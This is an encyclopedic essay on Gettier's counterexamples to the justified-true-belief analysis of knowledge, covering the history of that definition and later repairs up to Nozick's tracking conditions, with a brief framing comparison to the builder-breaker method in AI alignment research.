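# Counterexamples and the search for a definition of knowledge, with the comparison to AI alignment's builder-breaker method

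## Gettier's counterexamples and the definition they were aimed at

The analysis of knowledge is the attempt, within epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and belief), to state exactly what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. Its best-known episode began in June 1963, when Edmund Gettier, a philosopher at Wayne State University, published a three-page paper in the journal *Analysis*. He described two imaginary situations in which a man has a true and well-supported belief that, Gettier held, is not knowledge. Most epistemologists agreed. They amended the definition he had attacked, found counterexamples to the amendments, and amended it again, but no definition has won general acceptance since.

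Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use a similar method. One proposes a scheme, another describes how it could fail, and the first revises it. Whether they risk the same endless revision depends partly on why philosophers kept revising their definitions of knowledge, and explaining that starts with how Gettier's two cases work.

### What an analysis claims

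The knowledge at issue is knowledge *that* something is the case, such as knowing that Alyssa is a musician. Knowing Alyssa personally is a different matter. An *analysis* of this kind of knowledge is a statement of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a person S to know that p, where p can be any proposition. The analysis Gettier attacked goes by the initials JTB, for "justified true belief":

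S knows that p if and only if all of these conditions hold:

1. it is true that p,
2. S believes p, and
3. S is justified in believing p.

The truth condition is there because nobody can know something false. For example, no one knows that 84 is a prime number. "Believes" means outright belief, which is close to having settled the question, and not just thinking p fairly likely. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, he was right but did not know. "Justified" is slightly misleading, since S need not have defended the belief to anyone. Most people could not say much in defence of five plus five making ten, but they still know it. The condition requires that good evidence support the belief and that S hold it because of that evidence. Someone who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood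 is dangerous, and comes to believe it is dangerous because they saw a black cat, has good reason for the belief but does not hold it for that reason.

All of these examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an entry last revised in January 2026, where there is also an explanation of why the "if and only if" has to be a strong one. It would not be enough for JTB to fit every person who has ever lived. An analysis is supposed to hold in every possible case, so the full claim, for any S and p, is

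□ (K ↔ (T ∧ B ∧ J)),

where the box means "necessarily" and the letters stand for S's knowing that p, p's truth, S's belief and S's justification. To refute a claim about all possible cases one needs a single possible case, and an invented story will do as well as a real event. That is the whole reason epistemologists can argue with made-up people. It also means that rarity is no defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* contains the concession that few of anyone's actual justified true beliefs resemble the ones in Gettier's stories, but JTB is false if even one such story is possible.

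A *counterexample* to JTB is a possible case in which one side of the biconditional holds and the other does not. According to JTB, the three conditions are jointly sufficient for knowledge, so a case in which S meets all three and does not know (T ∧ B ∧ J ∧ ¬K) refutes it. Each condition is also supposed to be necessary, so a case in which S knows without meeting one of them would refute JTB too.

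Colin Radford argued in 1966 that belief is not necessary for knowledge. In his example, Albert is quizzed on English history, insists that he doesn't know any, and thinks he is guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. The answer is correct, and so are many of his others, which suggests that he once learned these facts and never forgot them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it.

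Radford's argument depends on two judgements about Albert, that he knows and that he does not believe, and philosophers have resisted each. Some credit him with a tacit belief; others say that an answer given with so little confidence is not knowledge. A judgement of this kind, that a described case is or is not an instance of the concept, is a *verdict*. The inference from a verdict to a refutation is short and hard to fault, so someone who wants to keep the analysis has to reject the verdict or deny that the case, as described, meets the analysis's conditions.

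Philosophers can answer a counterexample to necessity by dropping or weakening a condition. Gettier's cases are counterexamples to sufficiency, which don't show that any of the three conditions is unnecessary, so the obvious response was to keep all three and add a fourth, as the first generation of repairs did.

### The ten coins and the Ford

Gettier (1963) opened *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* with two points about justification. First, a person can be justified, in the sense that knowledge requires, in believing a false proposition. Second, if S is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and S deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q. Turri's *In Gettier's wake* restates these points in the terms epistemologists now use, as the claims that justification is not "factive" (it does not guarantee truth) and that it is closed under deductive entailment.

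Gettier's opening point rests on *fallibilism*, the more general view that a belief can have all the justification knowledge requires and still be false. A *closure* principle is any principle on which a status such as justification or knowledge carries over from a belief to what one competently deduces from it. Gettier's version needs its clause about accepting Q *as a result of* the deduction because JTB requires that S actually hold the belief on good grounds.

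In Case I, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will be selected, and Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket ten minutes ago. So he has good grounds to believe

(d) Jones is the man who will get the job, and he has ten coins in his pocket.

From (d) he deduces

(e) The man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

The deduction is valid, so by closure Smith is justified in believing (e). But the president's assurance was wrong. Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. So (d) is false, but (e) is true, and Smith's belief in (e) meets every condition of JTB. Gettier called it "equally clear" that Smith does not know (e), because the number of coins in Smith's own pocket makes (e) true. Smith doesn't know that number, and he bases his belief on a count of the coins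 in the pocket of a man he wrongly expects to be hired.

Case II has the same shape with different logic inside. Smith has strong evidence that

(f) Jones owns a Ford.

Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has always owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is. He picks three places at random, Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk, and for each forms the proposition that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in that place. "Jones owns a Ford" entails all three, since a statement entails any "either-or" statement of which it is one half. Smith sees this and accepts all three on the strength of his belief about the Ford. But Jones does not currently own a Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith therefore has a justified true belief that either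 Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, but he does not know it.

The cases depend on both principles, so a defender of JTB might try to save the definition by rejecting one. Without fallibilism, the counterexamples fail, because (d) and (f) are false and Smith could not have been justified in believing them. But if only evidence that rules out all error can justify a belief, very few ordinary beliefs are justified, and under JTB people hardly ever have knowledge.

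Without closure, Smith could be justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford but not in believing that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. That would be odd, since Smith has just deduced the second belief from the first, and an either-or statement can never be less probable than one of its halves. Giving up closure would also not remove every case of this type. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described travellers on a hot day who think they see water. They are looking at a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water there under a rock. Their belief that there was water in that place was true, and it rested on what they seemed to see, with no obvious deduction for a critic of closure to block.

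Gettier also quoted and challenged two other analyses then in circulation. Roderick Chisholm had written that S knows that P when S accepts P, S has adequate evidence for P, and P is true. A. J. Ayer had required that S be sure that P and have the right to be sure. Gettier claimed that the same two cases, suitably reworded, refute both analyses, but he proposed no replacement.

If Gettier was right, justification is at most part of what turns a true belief into knowledge. Philosophers often use the word *warrant* for whatever must be added to true belief to get knowledge. "Knowledge is warranted true belief" is then true by definition, so it has no counterexamples, but it is also uninformative. This illustrates why most philosophers think that a necessarily true biconditional is not enough for an analysis. An analysis would also have to say what warrant consists in without using the idea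 of knowledge.

### How old was the definition?

Many textbooks say that Gettier overthrew a view philosophers had held since antiquity. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a chapter in a current introductory textbook, says that JTB was "generally accepted" for over 2,000 years after Plato. Laurence BonJour, in a passage that Turri quotes, claimed more cautiously that nearly all philosophers seriously concerned with knowledge took some version of it for granted from Descartes until the mid-twentieth century.

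Gettier himself claimed much less. He wrote of attempts to define knowledge made "in recent years", cited books from 1956 and 1957, and added in a footnote that Plato "seems to be considering" such a definition in the *Theaetetus* and is "perhaps accepting" one in the *Meno*. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a correct opinion becomes knowledge once it is tied down by an explanation of why it is so, which is close to JTB. But that is one passage, and for most of the history of philosophy readers took Plato's view from elsewhere. Antognazza (2014), in *The Benefit to Philosophy of the Study of Its History*, points to the *Republic*, where knowledge and belief are different powers of the mind. Knowledge grasps what really is, and belief judges appearances. She finds that Aristotle, the Stoics, the scholastics, Descartes, Spinoza, Locke and Leibniz also treated the two as different in kind,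 which would mean that no added condition could turn a belief into knowledge.

Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, agrees that JTB was not the traditional view. He argues that nearly all Western philosophers until about 1950 thought that to know is to have a belief with a discernible mark of truth, a property that only true beliefs can have and that a sufficiently attentive believer can always recognise. Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas are the model. Gettier's cases do not threaten this view, because nothing Smith can discern guarantees that he is right, and so the view does not count his belief as knowledge. The view's problem is scepticism, since so few beliefs have such a mark. Dutant admits that this picture is crude, and it is hard to reconcile with Antognazza's, in which knowledge was not a sort of belief at all. If either is right, there was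 no long tradition of defining knowledge as true belief with fallible justification.

The best evidence against the standard story is how recently the definition came to be called traditional. Dutant documents that Chisholm presented it in the 1950s as something he himself "suggested", called it "common" in 1966, and was calling it "traditional" by 1977. Dutant dates the standard story to between 1960, when an encyclopedia entry by Gilbert Ryle still gave the older account, and 1967, when one by Anthony Quinton presented JTB as the traditional view and Gettier as its refuter. Mark Kaplan had questioned the story in 1985 to little effect. Le Morvan, who had also argued that the story is false, went on to ask in *More on knowledge before Gettier* (2024) when the claim first appeared in print.

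Stories like Gettier's are much older than the dispute. Apart from Dharmottara's mirage, there is Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, which happens to show the right time when someone looks at it, and Alexius Meinong's man with a pathological ringing in his ears, who hears it just as somebody rings the doorbell. Russell offered his case as a true belief that is not knowledge, but drew no conclusion from the fact that the belief seems justified. According to *Sed ubi Socrates currit?* (Hilpinen 2017), medieval philosophers used such cases as objections to the view that knowledge is firmly held true belief, and proposed extra conditions to meet them. This small cycle of counterexample and repair took place several centuries before Gettier, and it is hard to reconcile with any claim that everyone before the twentieth century treated knowledge and belief as separate.

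By 1963, the method of testing the definition was newer than the definition itself. Verhaegh's *Justified True Belief* (2025) traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Verhaegh examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Several of their authors thought it indefinable. In 1947 Ayer proposed that to know is to have a true belief backed by good evidence. Two years later the Oxford philosopher A. D. Woozley gave a similar but stricter list of conditions, which also required the knower to be right about the evidence and about how it bears on the proposition. In 1952 Ryle remarked that there was "quite a vogue" for defining knowledge as true belief with reasons.

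Norman Malcolm, an American who had studied with G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein, used invented cases. In a 1952 paper he imagined friends deciding whether to walk in Cascadilla gorge, which may be dry. One of them says there will be water, and they find some. If she had no particular reason, she merely thought so and was right, but if her reason was that it rained three days ago, we are inclined to say that she knew. Only the reason differs, so Malcolm concluded that knowing requires a reason. In a second pair of cases, she has seen plenty of water in the gorge that same morning. If they find water, she knew, but if they find the gorge dry, she only believed, although her evidence was the same both times. This is very close to the fallibilism Gettier relied on eleven years later, which holds that evidence good enough for knowledge can also support a false belief.

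Malcolm then claimed that knowledge also requires confidence, and Woozley replied in 1953 with a counterexample of his own, an excellent student who is too nervous to trust her answers but gets every one of them right. (Radford's Albert is a similar case.) So philosophers were already proposing conditions for knowledge and testing them with counterexamples before Gettier published anything. Gettier learned this method at Cornell, where Malcolm directed the graduate programme, and in his 1961 dissertation he acknowledged Malcolm's "dominant influence" on his development.

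The method had some eminent opponents in those years. Russell thought knowledge "a term incapable of precision", and Wittgenstein denied that understanding a general word means finding something common to everything it applies to. Gettier took up neither objection and assumed, as Ayer and Malcolm had, that an everyday concept has conditions one can state exactly, and that the way to test them is to judge imaginary cases.

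## Repairs that add a fourth condition

To add a fourth condition to JTB, a philosopher must first diagnose what went wrong in Smith's reasoning or surroundings, then write a clause that rules it out. The new clause can fail by counting someone as knowing who does not, or by excluding someone who does know. Several of the amendments below fixed one of these faults but introduced the other.

### No false lemmas

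Michael Clark proposed the earliest of these repairs in 1963, the year of Gettier's paper. He argued that Smith lacks knowledge because he reasons through a falsehood, in one case about who will get the job and in the other about the Ford. A lemma is an intermediate conclusion, and the *no false lemmas* analysis adds to JTB the condition that S does not infer p from any falsehood.

This repair keeps fallibilism and closure, so Smith's conclusions are still justified, but they are not knowledge. The clause may also cover Russell's stopped clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that anyone who reads the time from it relies partly on the false belief that the clock is working.

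In Roderick Chisholm's example, someone looks into a field, sees what looks exactly like a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a disguised dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind a hill. Nearly all epistemologists deny that this true and justified belief is knowledge. Whether it violates Clark's clause depends on how the story is told. In Turri's version, the observer thinks "That's a sheep" and *concludes* that there is at least one in the field, so there is a false lemma and the clause gives the right result. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the belief occurs to the observer instantly, with no step before it.

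The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a case designed to remove the ambiguity. James, on a park bench, sees a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight, and believes that there is a dog in the field. There is a real dog there, a few feet from the robot, but James cannot see it. He seems to get his belief directly from what he sees. If so, he does not infer it at all, so he trivially does not infer it from a falsehood.

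Even if seeing always involves some quick, unnoticed inference, as a defender of the clause could reply, the clause still has to handle cases in which a person plainly does infer, but only from truths. The best-known case adapts a story of Keith Lehrer's. Smith's colleague Nogot drives a Ford, has ownership papers for it and is generally honest, so Smith believes that Nogot owns a Ford and infers that someone in his office owns one. Nogot is a fraud and owns no Ford, but another colleague, Havit, does. Smith's inference here relies on a false lemma, which Feldman (1974) removed in *An alleged defect in Gettier counter-examples*. In his variant, which *The Gettier Literature* (2007), a seminar handout of such cases, labels "existential Nogot", Smith never uses the premise that Nogot owns a Ford. He starts from the true premise that someone in his office drives a Ford and has shown him papers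 for it, and infers directly that someone in his office owns one. His evidence is as good as before, and the usual verdict is still that he does not know.

Turri gets a similar result by making the false lemma true by accident. Dr. Lamb believes that her student Linus owns a Lamborghini, because he drives one and holds a title with his name and birthday on it, and she infers that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. The car belongs to Linus's cousin, who has the same name and birthday, but another of her students does own a Lamborghini, unknown to her. Suppose the cousin has just died and left the car to Linus, who has not heard. The lemma "Linus owns a Lamborghini" is now true, but Dr. Lamb still doesn't seem to know that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini.

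If a falsehood can prevent knowledge without serving as a premise, the clause has to cover more than premises. William Lycan defended such a version in 2006, on which knowledge must not rest on any false *assumption*, including those a person never puts into words. The extension is plausible case by case. Feldman's Smith assumes that the papers he saw are genuine, James assumes that the thing moving on the grass is an animal, and Dr. Lamb assumes that Linus is being honest with her.

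It is hard to say what a person is assuming. People rely on many things they have never thought about, and some of these are bound to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia article raises this worry about any ban on false evidence. If every belief rests, at least implicitly, on some falsehood, such a ban would leave hardly any knowledge. The worry applies more strongly to Lycan's version than to Clark's, because Lycan's counts more things as part of what a belief rests on.

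Even Clark's narrower clause excludes people who do know. In another of Lehrer's cases, Smith has equally strong evidence about both colleagues. He believes that Nogot and Havit each own a Ford, and infers that someone in his office does. His belief about Nogot is false, but his belief about Havit is true and would have been enough, and most people judge that he knows. Turri describes a case in which the only premise is false. Bill sees Monica come in wearing a dress he takes to be indigo, and concludes that it isn't scarlet. The dress is ultramarine, yet it would be strange to deny that Bill knows it isn't scarlet. The principle at stake is called "counter-closure", a name that *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* attributes to Federico Luzzi. On this principle, anyone who knows p by competently inferring it from q also knows q. Bill is a counterexample, because his premise is false and nobody can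 know a falsehood.

Lehrer had already proposed in 1965 that a false belief should count against knowledge only if the person could not discard it without seriously weakening the evidence for p. Smith can discard his belief about Nogot because he still has his evidence about Havit, and Bill can replace "indigo" with "some kind of blue". When only Nogot has shown him any papers, Smith has no other evidence to rely on. The amendment sorts these cases correctly, and it would help Lycan too, since people could do without most of the false things they take for granted. But it replaces a sharp condition with a matter of degree. Nobody has said how easy it must be to discard the false belief, or how much weaker the remaining evidence can be before it no longer supports knowledge.

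### No defeaters

In Brian Skyrms's 1967 example, a pyromaniac takes a match from a box of Sure-Fire matches. Because the brand has an excellent record and the match is dry, he infers that it will light. It does light, but only because a rare burst of "Q-radiation" reaches it as he strikes it. Impurities would otherwise have prevented it from lighting. His stated premises are all true, but the problem seems to be that his evidence leaves out the match's impurity.

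Lehrer and Thomas Paxson turned this diagnosis into an analysis in 1969, following a suggestion of Chisholm's. On their account, most knowledge is undefeated justified true belief, and most of their paper's work goes into saying what "undefeated" means. Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson*, sets out their successive definitions. The first is simple. Suppose that evidence e completely justifies S in believing p. A statement q *defeats* that justification if and only if

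1. q is true, and
2. e and q together do not completely justify S in believing p.

The pyromaniac's defeater is the fact that his match is impure, and Smith's is the fact that Nogot owns no Ford. For the person looking at the disguised dog, the defeater is the fact that the animal is a dog.

It matters that the definition is about *adding* q to the evidence S already has. A looser version would be about what S would be justified in believing if S found out that q, and a case from Feldman is a problem for it. Smith is in his study and can see that his radio is off. A station happens to be playing a Neil Diamond song. If Smith had learned this in the usual way, with the radio on, he would not have been justified in believing that it was off. But a song he can't hear doesn't stop him from knowing that his radio is off. If we add the fact that the song is playing to his current evidence, he is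 still justified in believing that the radio is off.

In Lehrer and Paxson's own counterexample to the simple definition, a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a book from the library. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother has said that Tom was not in the library and that his twin brother John was the thief. If the fact that she said this were added to the professor's evidence, that evidence would no longer completely justify his belief that Tom took the book. So by the simple definition, the professor does not know that Tom took it. But Mrs. Grabit is a pathological liar, and it would be odd if a lie the professor never heard could take away what he learned by watching Tom steal the book.

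The fact that Mrs. Grabit made her statement is a *misleading defeater*, a truth that would undermine a person's justification although some further truth (here, that she lies all the time) would restore it. Later writers have added other examples, including an insane bishop who denounces a genuine priest at a wedding and an insane dean who is certain that a newly tenured professor did not get tenure. A defeasibility analysis has to exclude all of these defeaters while still counting the truth about Nogot's Ford as one.

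Lehrer and Paxson added that q defeats S's justification only if S is completely justified in believing q to be *false*. Smith is completely justified in believing that Nogot owns a Ford, so the true statement that Nogot owns no Ford defeats his justification. The professor had no beliefs about Mrs. Grabit and no grounds for any, and his case against Tom didn't depend on her keeping quiet, so her lie is not a defeater.

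The distinction is attractive, but it is less clear in cases further from the two it came from. Gilbert Harman described a man who reads a true newspaper report of a political assassination, written by a reliable eyewitness. To prevent a panic, the victim's associates have filled the other media with false reports that the victim survived. Nearly everybody believes these denials, but the man happens to have missed them. Many philosophers have said that he does not know that the victim is dead, although *The Gettier Literature* puts a question mark after that verdict. He has never heard the denials, just as the professor never heard Mrs. Grabit's lie. The difference, if there is one, must be that the man has some reason to think the other papers agree with his own, whereas the professor has no reason to think anything about the thief's mother. It is hard to say whether that reason makes the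 man "completely justified" in believing that there have been no denials.

Another way to exclude misleading defeaters is to let further truths cancel them. On this proposal, knowledge is *ultimately* undefeated justified true belief. A truth F that destroys S's justification does no harm if there is another truth F* such that S's evidence, F and F* together justify the belief. In the Grabit case, F is the truth that Mrs. Grabit made her statement, and F* is the truth that she was lying. Turri shows that the proposal also brings back Gettier's original problem. In the Nogot case, let F be the truth that Nogot owns no Ford and F* the truth that Havit, who works in the same office, owns one. Evidence that includes F* justifies the belief that someone in the office owns a Ford, so Smith's justification is ultimately undefeated, and on this proposal he knows. The same problem arises in every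 Gettier case, because the belief is true, so some truth that entails it can always serve as F*.

Defeasibility analyses still had defenders. *Defeasibility and gettierization a reminder* lists ten key works on them from 1965 to 2008, by Peter Klein, Marshall Swain, John Pollock, Risto Hilpinen, and Lehrer and Paxson. They all had to deal with the same difficulty. Everyone's evidence leaves out countless facts, some of which would weaken it if added, and an analysis has to specify which of them matter and by how much. Lehrer and Paxson's word "completely" does not settle this. Hauptli quotes Ralph Baergen's objection that justification comes in degrees. If "complete" means the highest degree, people rarely have it, and if it means something less, the analysis has to specify how much less.

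### A causal connection

In 1967, Alvin Goldman argued that Smith lacks knowledge because the facts that make his belief true have nothing to do with why he holds it. The belief about the ten coins is true because Smith himself gets the job and has ten coins in his pocket, but neither fact helped to produce the belief. When someone sees an actual sheep, by contrast, the sheep helps to cause the belief that it is there. Goldman's condition, in its simplest form, is that the fact that p causes S to believe that p.

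The Internet Encyclopedia article adds this condition to JTB as a fourth clause, whereas Goldman replaced justification with it. The main objections apply to both versions.

Mathematics is an obvious difficulty. Most epistemologists think that numbers have no effects. If they are right, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot cause anyone to believe it, although most people know it. Goldman restricted his theory to empirical propositions and thought that the old analysis would do for the rest, which is consistent but gives up on a single account of all knowledge. Generalizations about the world are also a difficulty. Someone may know that all ravens are black, but her belief was caused by the tiny fraction of ravens she has seen, not by the general fact. Facts about the future cannot cause present beliefs, so on the simple condition nobody ever knows that a match will light.

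Goldman's own theory was more flexible than the simple condition. He allowed the fact and the belief to be effects of a common cause, and he counted logical connections as links in a causal chain, so the general fact about ravens can be connected to the observer's belief through the ravens she has seen. The common-cause provision handles Skyrms's pyromaniac rather well. Ordinarily, the way the factory makes Sure-Fire matches explains both why a match lights and, through the brand's record, why he expects it to. In Skyrms's story, the match lights because of radiation, which played no part in his expectation. Turri judges that strategies for extending the theory to abstract and future facts have not satisfied many people.

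The causal condition is also too easy to meet. Turri adds a farmer to the story of the sheep. The presence of a sheep in the field caused the farmer to disguise the dog to fool the observer, and the disguise caused the observer to believe that there was a sheep. The condition holds, but the observer still doesn't know. Gettier's Case I can be changed in the same way. Suppose the president's decision to hire Smith caused him, as a joke, to tell Smith that Jones would be hired, and the jingle of the coins in Smith's own pocket gave Smith the idea of counting Jones's. Philosophers call such causal chains "deviant" and say that the fact must cause the belief in an appropriate way. That is surely right, but without an independent account of which ways are appropriate, this requirement is little more than a restatement of the verdict.

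In 1976 Goldman published a case, which he owed to Carl Ginet, in which the causal chain is not deviant at all. Henry is driving through a county where the roadside is full of barn façades, mere fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He has no reason to suspect this. He happens to look at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. The barn causes his belief in the most ordinary way, through good eyesight in good light. Most epistemologists judged that he does not know, because he would have been fooled by nearly anything else he might have looked at. (Surveys have since put that verdict in doubt, and some philosophers do not count the case as a Gettier case.)

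If the verdict is right, the simple causal condition is not sufficient for knowledge. Clark's clause doesn't exclude the case either, because Henry doesn't seem to infer that he sees a barn from anything, let alone from a falsehood. In Gettier's own cases, something goes wrong in how Smith's belief connects to the facts, and the belief is true only by coincidence. Henry's belief is connected to his barn in the normal way, and the problem comes entirely from the fake barns nearby that he might have looked at instead.

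The no-defeaters analysis has a candidate defeater here. Most of the apparent barns along this road are fakes, and adding that truth to Henry's evidence would ruin his justification. But under Lehrer and Paxson's amended definition, it counts as a defeater only if Henry is completely justified in believing it false. He has presumably never thought about barn façades, just as the professor had never thought about Mrs. Grabit. On the other hand, he has driven through a lot of countryside, and it has never been full of fakes. One can argue for either answer, and it is tempting to decide whether Henry is "completely justified" by first deciding whether he knows.

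### How the definitions grew

After amending their definition to handle the case of Mrs. Grabit, Lehrer and Paxson amended it again. Suppose the professor has excellent evidence that he was born in Miami, but he was actually born elsewhere. Consider the statement "The professor was not born in Miami, and Mrs. Grabit said that Tom was not in the library". Both halves are true, so the whole statement is true. The professor is completely justified in believing it false, because he is completely justified in believing the first half false. The statement also undermines his evidence against Tom, because of its second half. It is therefore a defeater by the amended definition, which again implies that the professor lacks knowledge about Tom, even though his mistake about his birthplace is irrelevant.

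So they added another condition. With the definition of "defeats" written out in full, their analysis is that S knows that p on the basis of evidence if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p,
3. some statement e completely justifies S in believing that p, and
4. no statement q meets all of these conditions:
   - (a) q is true,
   - (b) e and q together do not completely justify S in believing that p,
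   - (c) S is completely justified in believing that q is false,
   - (d) for every logical consequence r of q that would do the same damage to e's support for p, S is completely justified in believing that r is false.

Conditions 1 to 3 are JTB with a stricter standard of justification. Parts (a) and (b) are the reply to Gettier and deal with the Nogot case. Part (c) was added because of the Mrs. Grabit case. Part (d) rules out the statement about Miami, which implies that Mrs. Grabit said what she said. That fact alone would undermine the professor's justification, and the professor has no justification for believing it false. Part (d) also makes (c) redundant, because every statement is a logical consequence of itself, so any q that meets (b) and (d) already meets (c).

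In this wording the conditions take about eighty words, compared with fourteen for the three conditions of JTB. The longer analysis is also harder to apply, because to find out whether the professor knows who stole a book, one has to consider every true statement and, for some of them, all their logical consequences.

This definition covers only what Lehrer and Paxson called *nonbasic* knowledge, in which some other statement justifies the belief. They defined *basic* knowledge separately, with four conditions: the statement is true, the person believes it, the person is completely justified in believing it, and that justification doesn't depend on any other statement. They took no position on whether anyone has such knowledge, though they mention a crystal-gazer who is always right without having any evidence that she is. The definition of basic knowledge has no clause about defeaters, so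 if what James sees from his park bench justifies his belief about the dog without the help of any other statement, he meets it despite the robot. To exclude him, they would have to insist that his belief rests on a further statement, perhaps about how the thing in the field looks. Clark's defenders needed much the same claim about perception.

Many other people were also looking for an analysis immune to such cases, and research with that explicit aim spans at least several decades, according to *The maturation of the Gettier problem*. Shope (1983) surveyed about ten years of it in *The Analysis of Knowing*, which the publisher calls the first complete survey of the subject. According to a 1985 review, the book's bibliography has 225 items, and it contains so many examples that Shope gave each one a number as well as a name, such as "Judy's Mole". In a later survey chapter, he described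 eleven cases beyond Gettier's two, by the count in Philosophy News' *Gettier*, and each is a problem for at least one proposed solution.

Chisholm, who had supplied the sheep example and the suggestion behind the defeasibility analysis, repeatedly revised his own definition of knowledge between the 1960s and the 1980s, and it kept getting longer. He was so well known for working this way that Daniel Dennett's *Philosophical Lexicon*, a joke dictionary of words made from philosophers' names, has an entry for the verb "to chisholm", a pun on "chisel". It means to make one small alteration after another to a definition or an example. The entry illustrates it with someone who chisholms away at a numbered definition until the number is followed by a long row of prime marks, one for each revision. Shope reviewed a decade of other people's definitions and the counterexamples to them, then ended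 his book with his own definition of what he called "justified factual knowledge" and argued that it solved the Gettier problem.

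## Repairs that replace justification with a link to the truth

Goldman's causal theory dropped justification, while the other repairs of the 1960s added to it. Over the next two decades several philosophers followed Goldman, hoping that a condition tying the belief more directly to the fact would exclude both lucky guesses and Gettier's cases. Most such conditions are *externalist*, meaning that a person can meet them without being able to tell by reflection that they do. Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012) mentions the stock example of a chicken-sexer who reliably sorts male chicks from female ones but has no reasons to offer. Externalists say that the chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male. Internalists, who hold that a knower must have grounds available on reflection, deny this.

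### Reliable processes

The simplest analysis of this kind keeps JTB's first two conditions and replaces justification with the requirement that a reliable cognitive process produced S's belief.

A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. Looking at something nearby in good light is reliable, unlike guessing. Goldman defended *reliabilism* about justification in 1979 and extended it to knowledge in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske thought reliability had an advantage over justification because it made more room for knowledge in animals.

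Another argument starts with two people who have exactly the same experiences, memories and trains of thought. One lives an ordinary life, while a demon makes nearly all of the other's beliefs about the world false. If justification depends only on what goes on in a person's mind, the two are equally justified. So justification of that kind does not make a belief objectively likely to be true, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* points out, whereas reliability does by definition.

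A reliable process makes a belief likely to be true, but not certain, and William Harper used this gap to construct a counterexample in 1996. Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford. He was there when she bought her Pinto, he has seen the title in her name, she has never deceived anyone, and she drove him to work in the car this morning. At noon a terrorist's bomb vaporises the Pinto, and at the same moment Jones wins a Ford Falcon in the state lottery. An hour later Smith, unaware of either event, still believes that Jones owns a Ford. His belief is true and was produced by reliable processes, but he does not know that Jones owns a Ford.

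Harper's counterexample needs only a process that sometimes errs and a coincidence that cancels the error. Two years earlier, Linda Zagzebski had based a general argument on the same observation. A reliabilist could deny that Smith knows by requiring a process that never errs, but hardly any human process would qualify. The simple condition also counts Henry as knowing that he sees a barn, because his eyesight is as reliable among the façades as anywhere else.

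### Harmless and harmful luck

Harper's Smith seems to be right by luck. Peter Unger built an analysis of knowledge on that idea in 1968, but he saw that it needs qualifying, because luck plays a part in much ordinary knowledge. Someone who witnesses a car accident knows that it happened, although it was an accident. The only survivor of a plane crash is lucky to exist but knows that she survived. A man shot in the head is lucky to be able to know anything if the bullet just missed the parts of the brain he thinks with, but he may well know that somebody shot him.

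A person can also be lucky in the evidence they have. During a bank robbery, the robber's mask slips for a moment, and a teller who happens to look up sees that he is the bank's president. She knows who the robber is. Mylan Engel (1992) called this kind of luck *evidential* and distinguished it from *veritic* luck, in which the belief is true by luck, given the person's evidence. The teller has only evidential luck, because given what she saw, it is no accident that she is right. Smith has veritic luck, since his evidence is all about a car that no longer exists.

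Engel applied the distinction to Harman's newspaper reader, who has missed the false denials of an assassination. He held that the reader does know, because the reader is lucky only in having good evidence and not the bad evidence everyone else has. Hamid Vahid objected in 2001 that a person also lacks knowledge if they could easily have been unjustified in the same belief. By that standard the newspaper reader would not know, but neither would the bank teller, who could easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer.

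Engel's definition of veritic luck contains the word "luck", so it is not enough on its own to classify a new case. The accounts below are attempts to replace the word with a claim about what the person would have believed, or how easily they could have gone wrong, if things had been different.

### Nozick's tracking conditions

Robert Nozick published the best-known of these in 1981. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, sets it out as four conditions for S's knowing that p:

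1. p is true,
2. S believes it,
3. S would not believe it if it were false, and
4. S would believe it if it were true.

Condition 3 is *sensitivity*. To test it, philosophers consider the nearest possible worlds in which p is false, meaning those that differ from the actual world only as much as p's falsehood requires, and ask whether S believes p there. Nozick meant condition 4 to require more than that p is true and S believes it. S would also have to go on believing p if circumstances were slightly different and p were still true. None of the four conditions mentions reasons or evidence.

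Sensitivity deals easily with Gettier's second case. If Brown had been in Tarragona rather than Barcelona, Smith would still have believed that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, because his belief came from the evidence about the Ford. Sensitivity also explains a puzzle about lotteries. Pritchard's Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery with very long odds. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. She is right, but most epistemologists deny that she knows it. If she reads the result in a reliable newspaper, she does know, although the chance of a misprint is surely greater than her chance of winning was. Sensitivity can therefore explain the difference between the two cases, while the probability of error cannot. If Lottie's ticket had won, she would still have believed from the odds that it had lost, but the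 newspaper would have printed her numbers as the winning ones.

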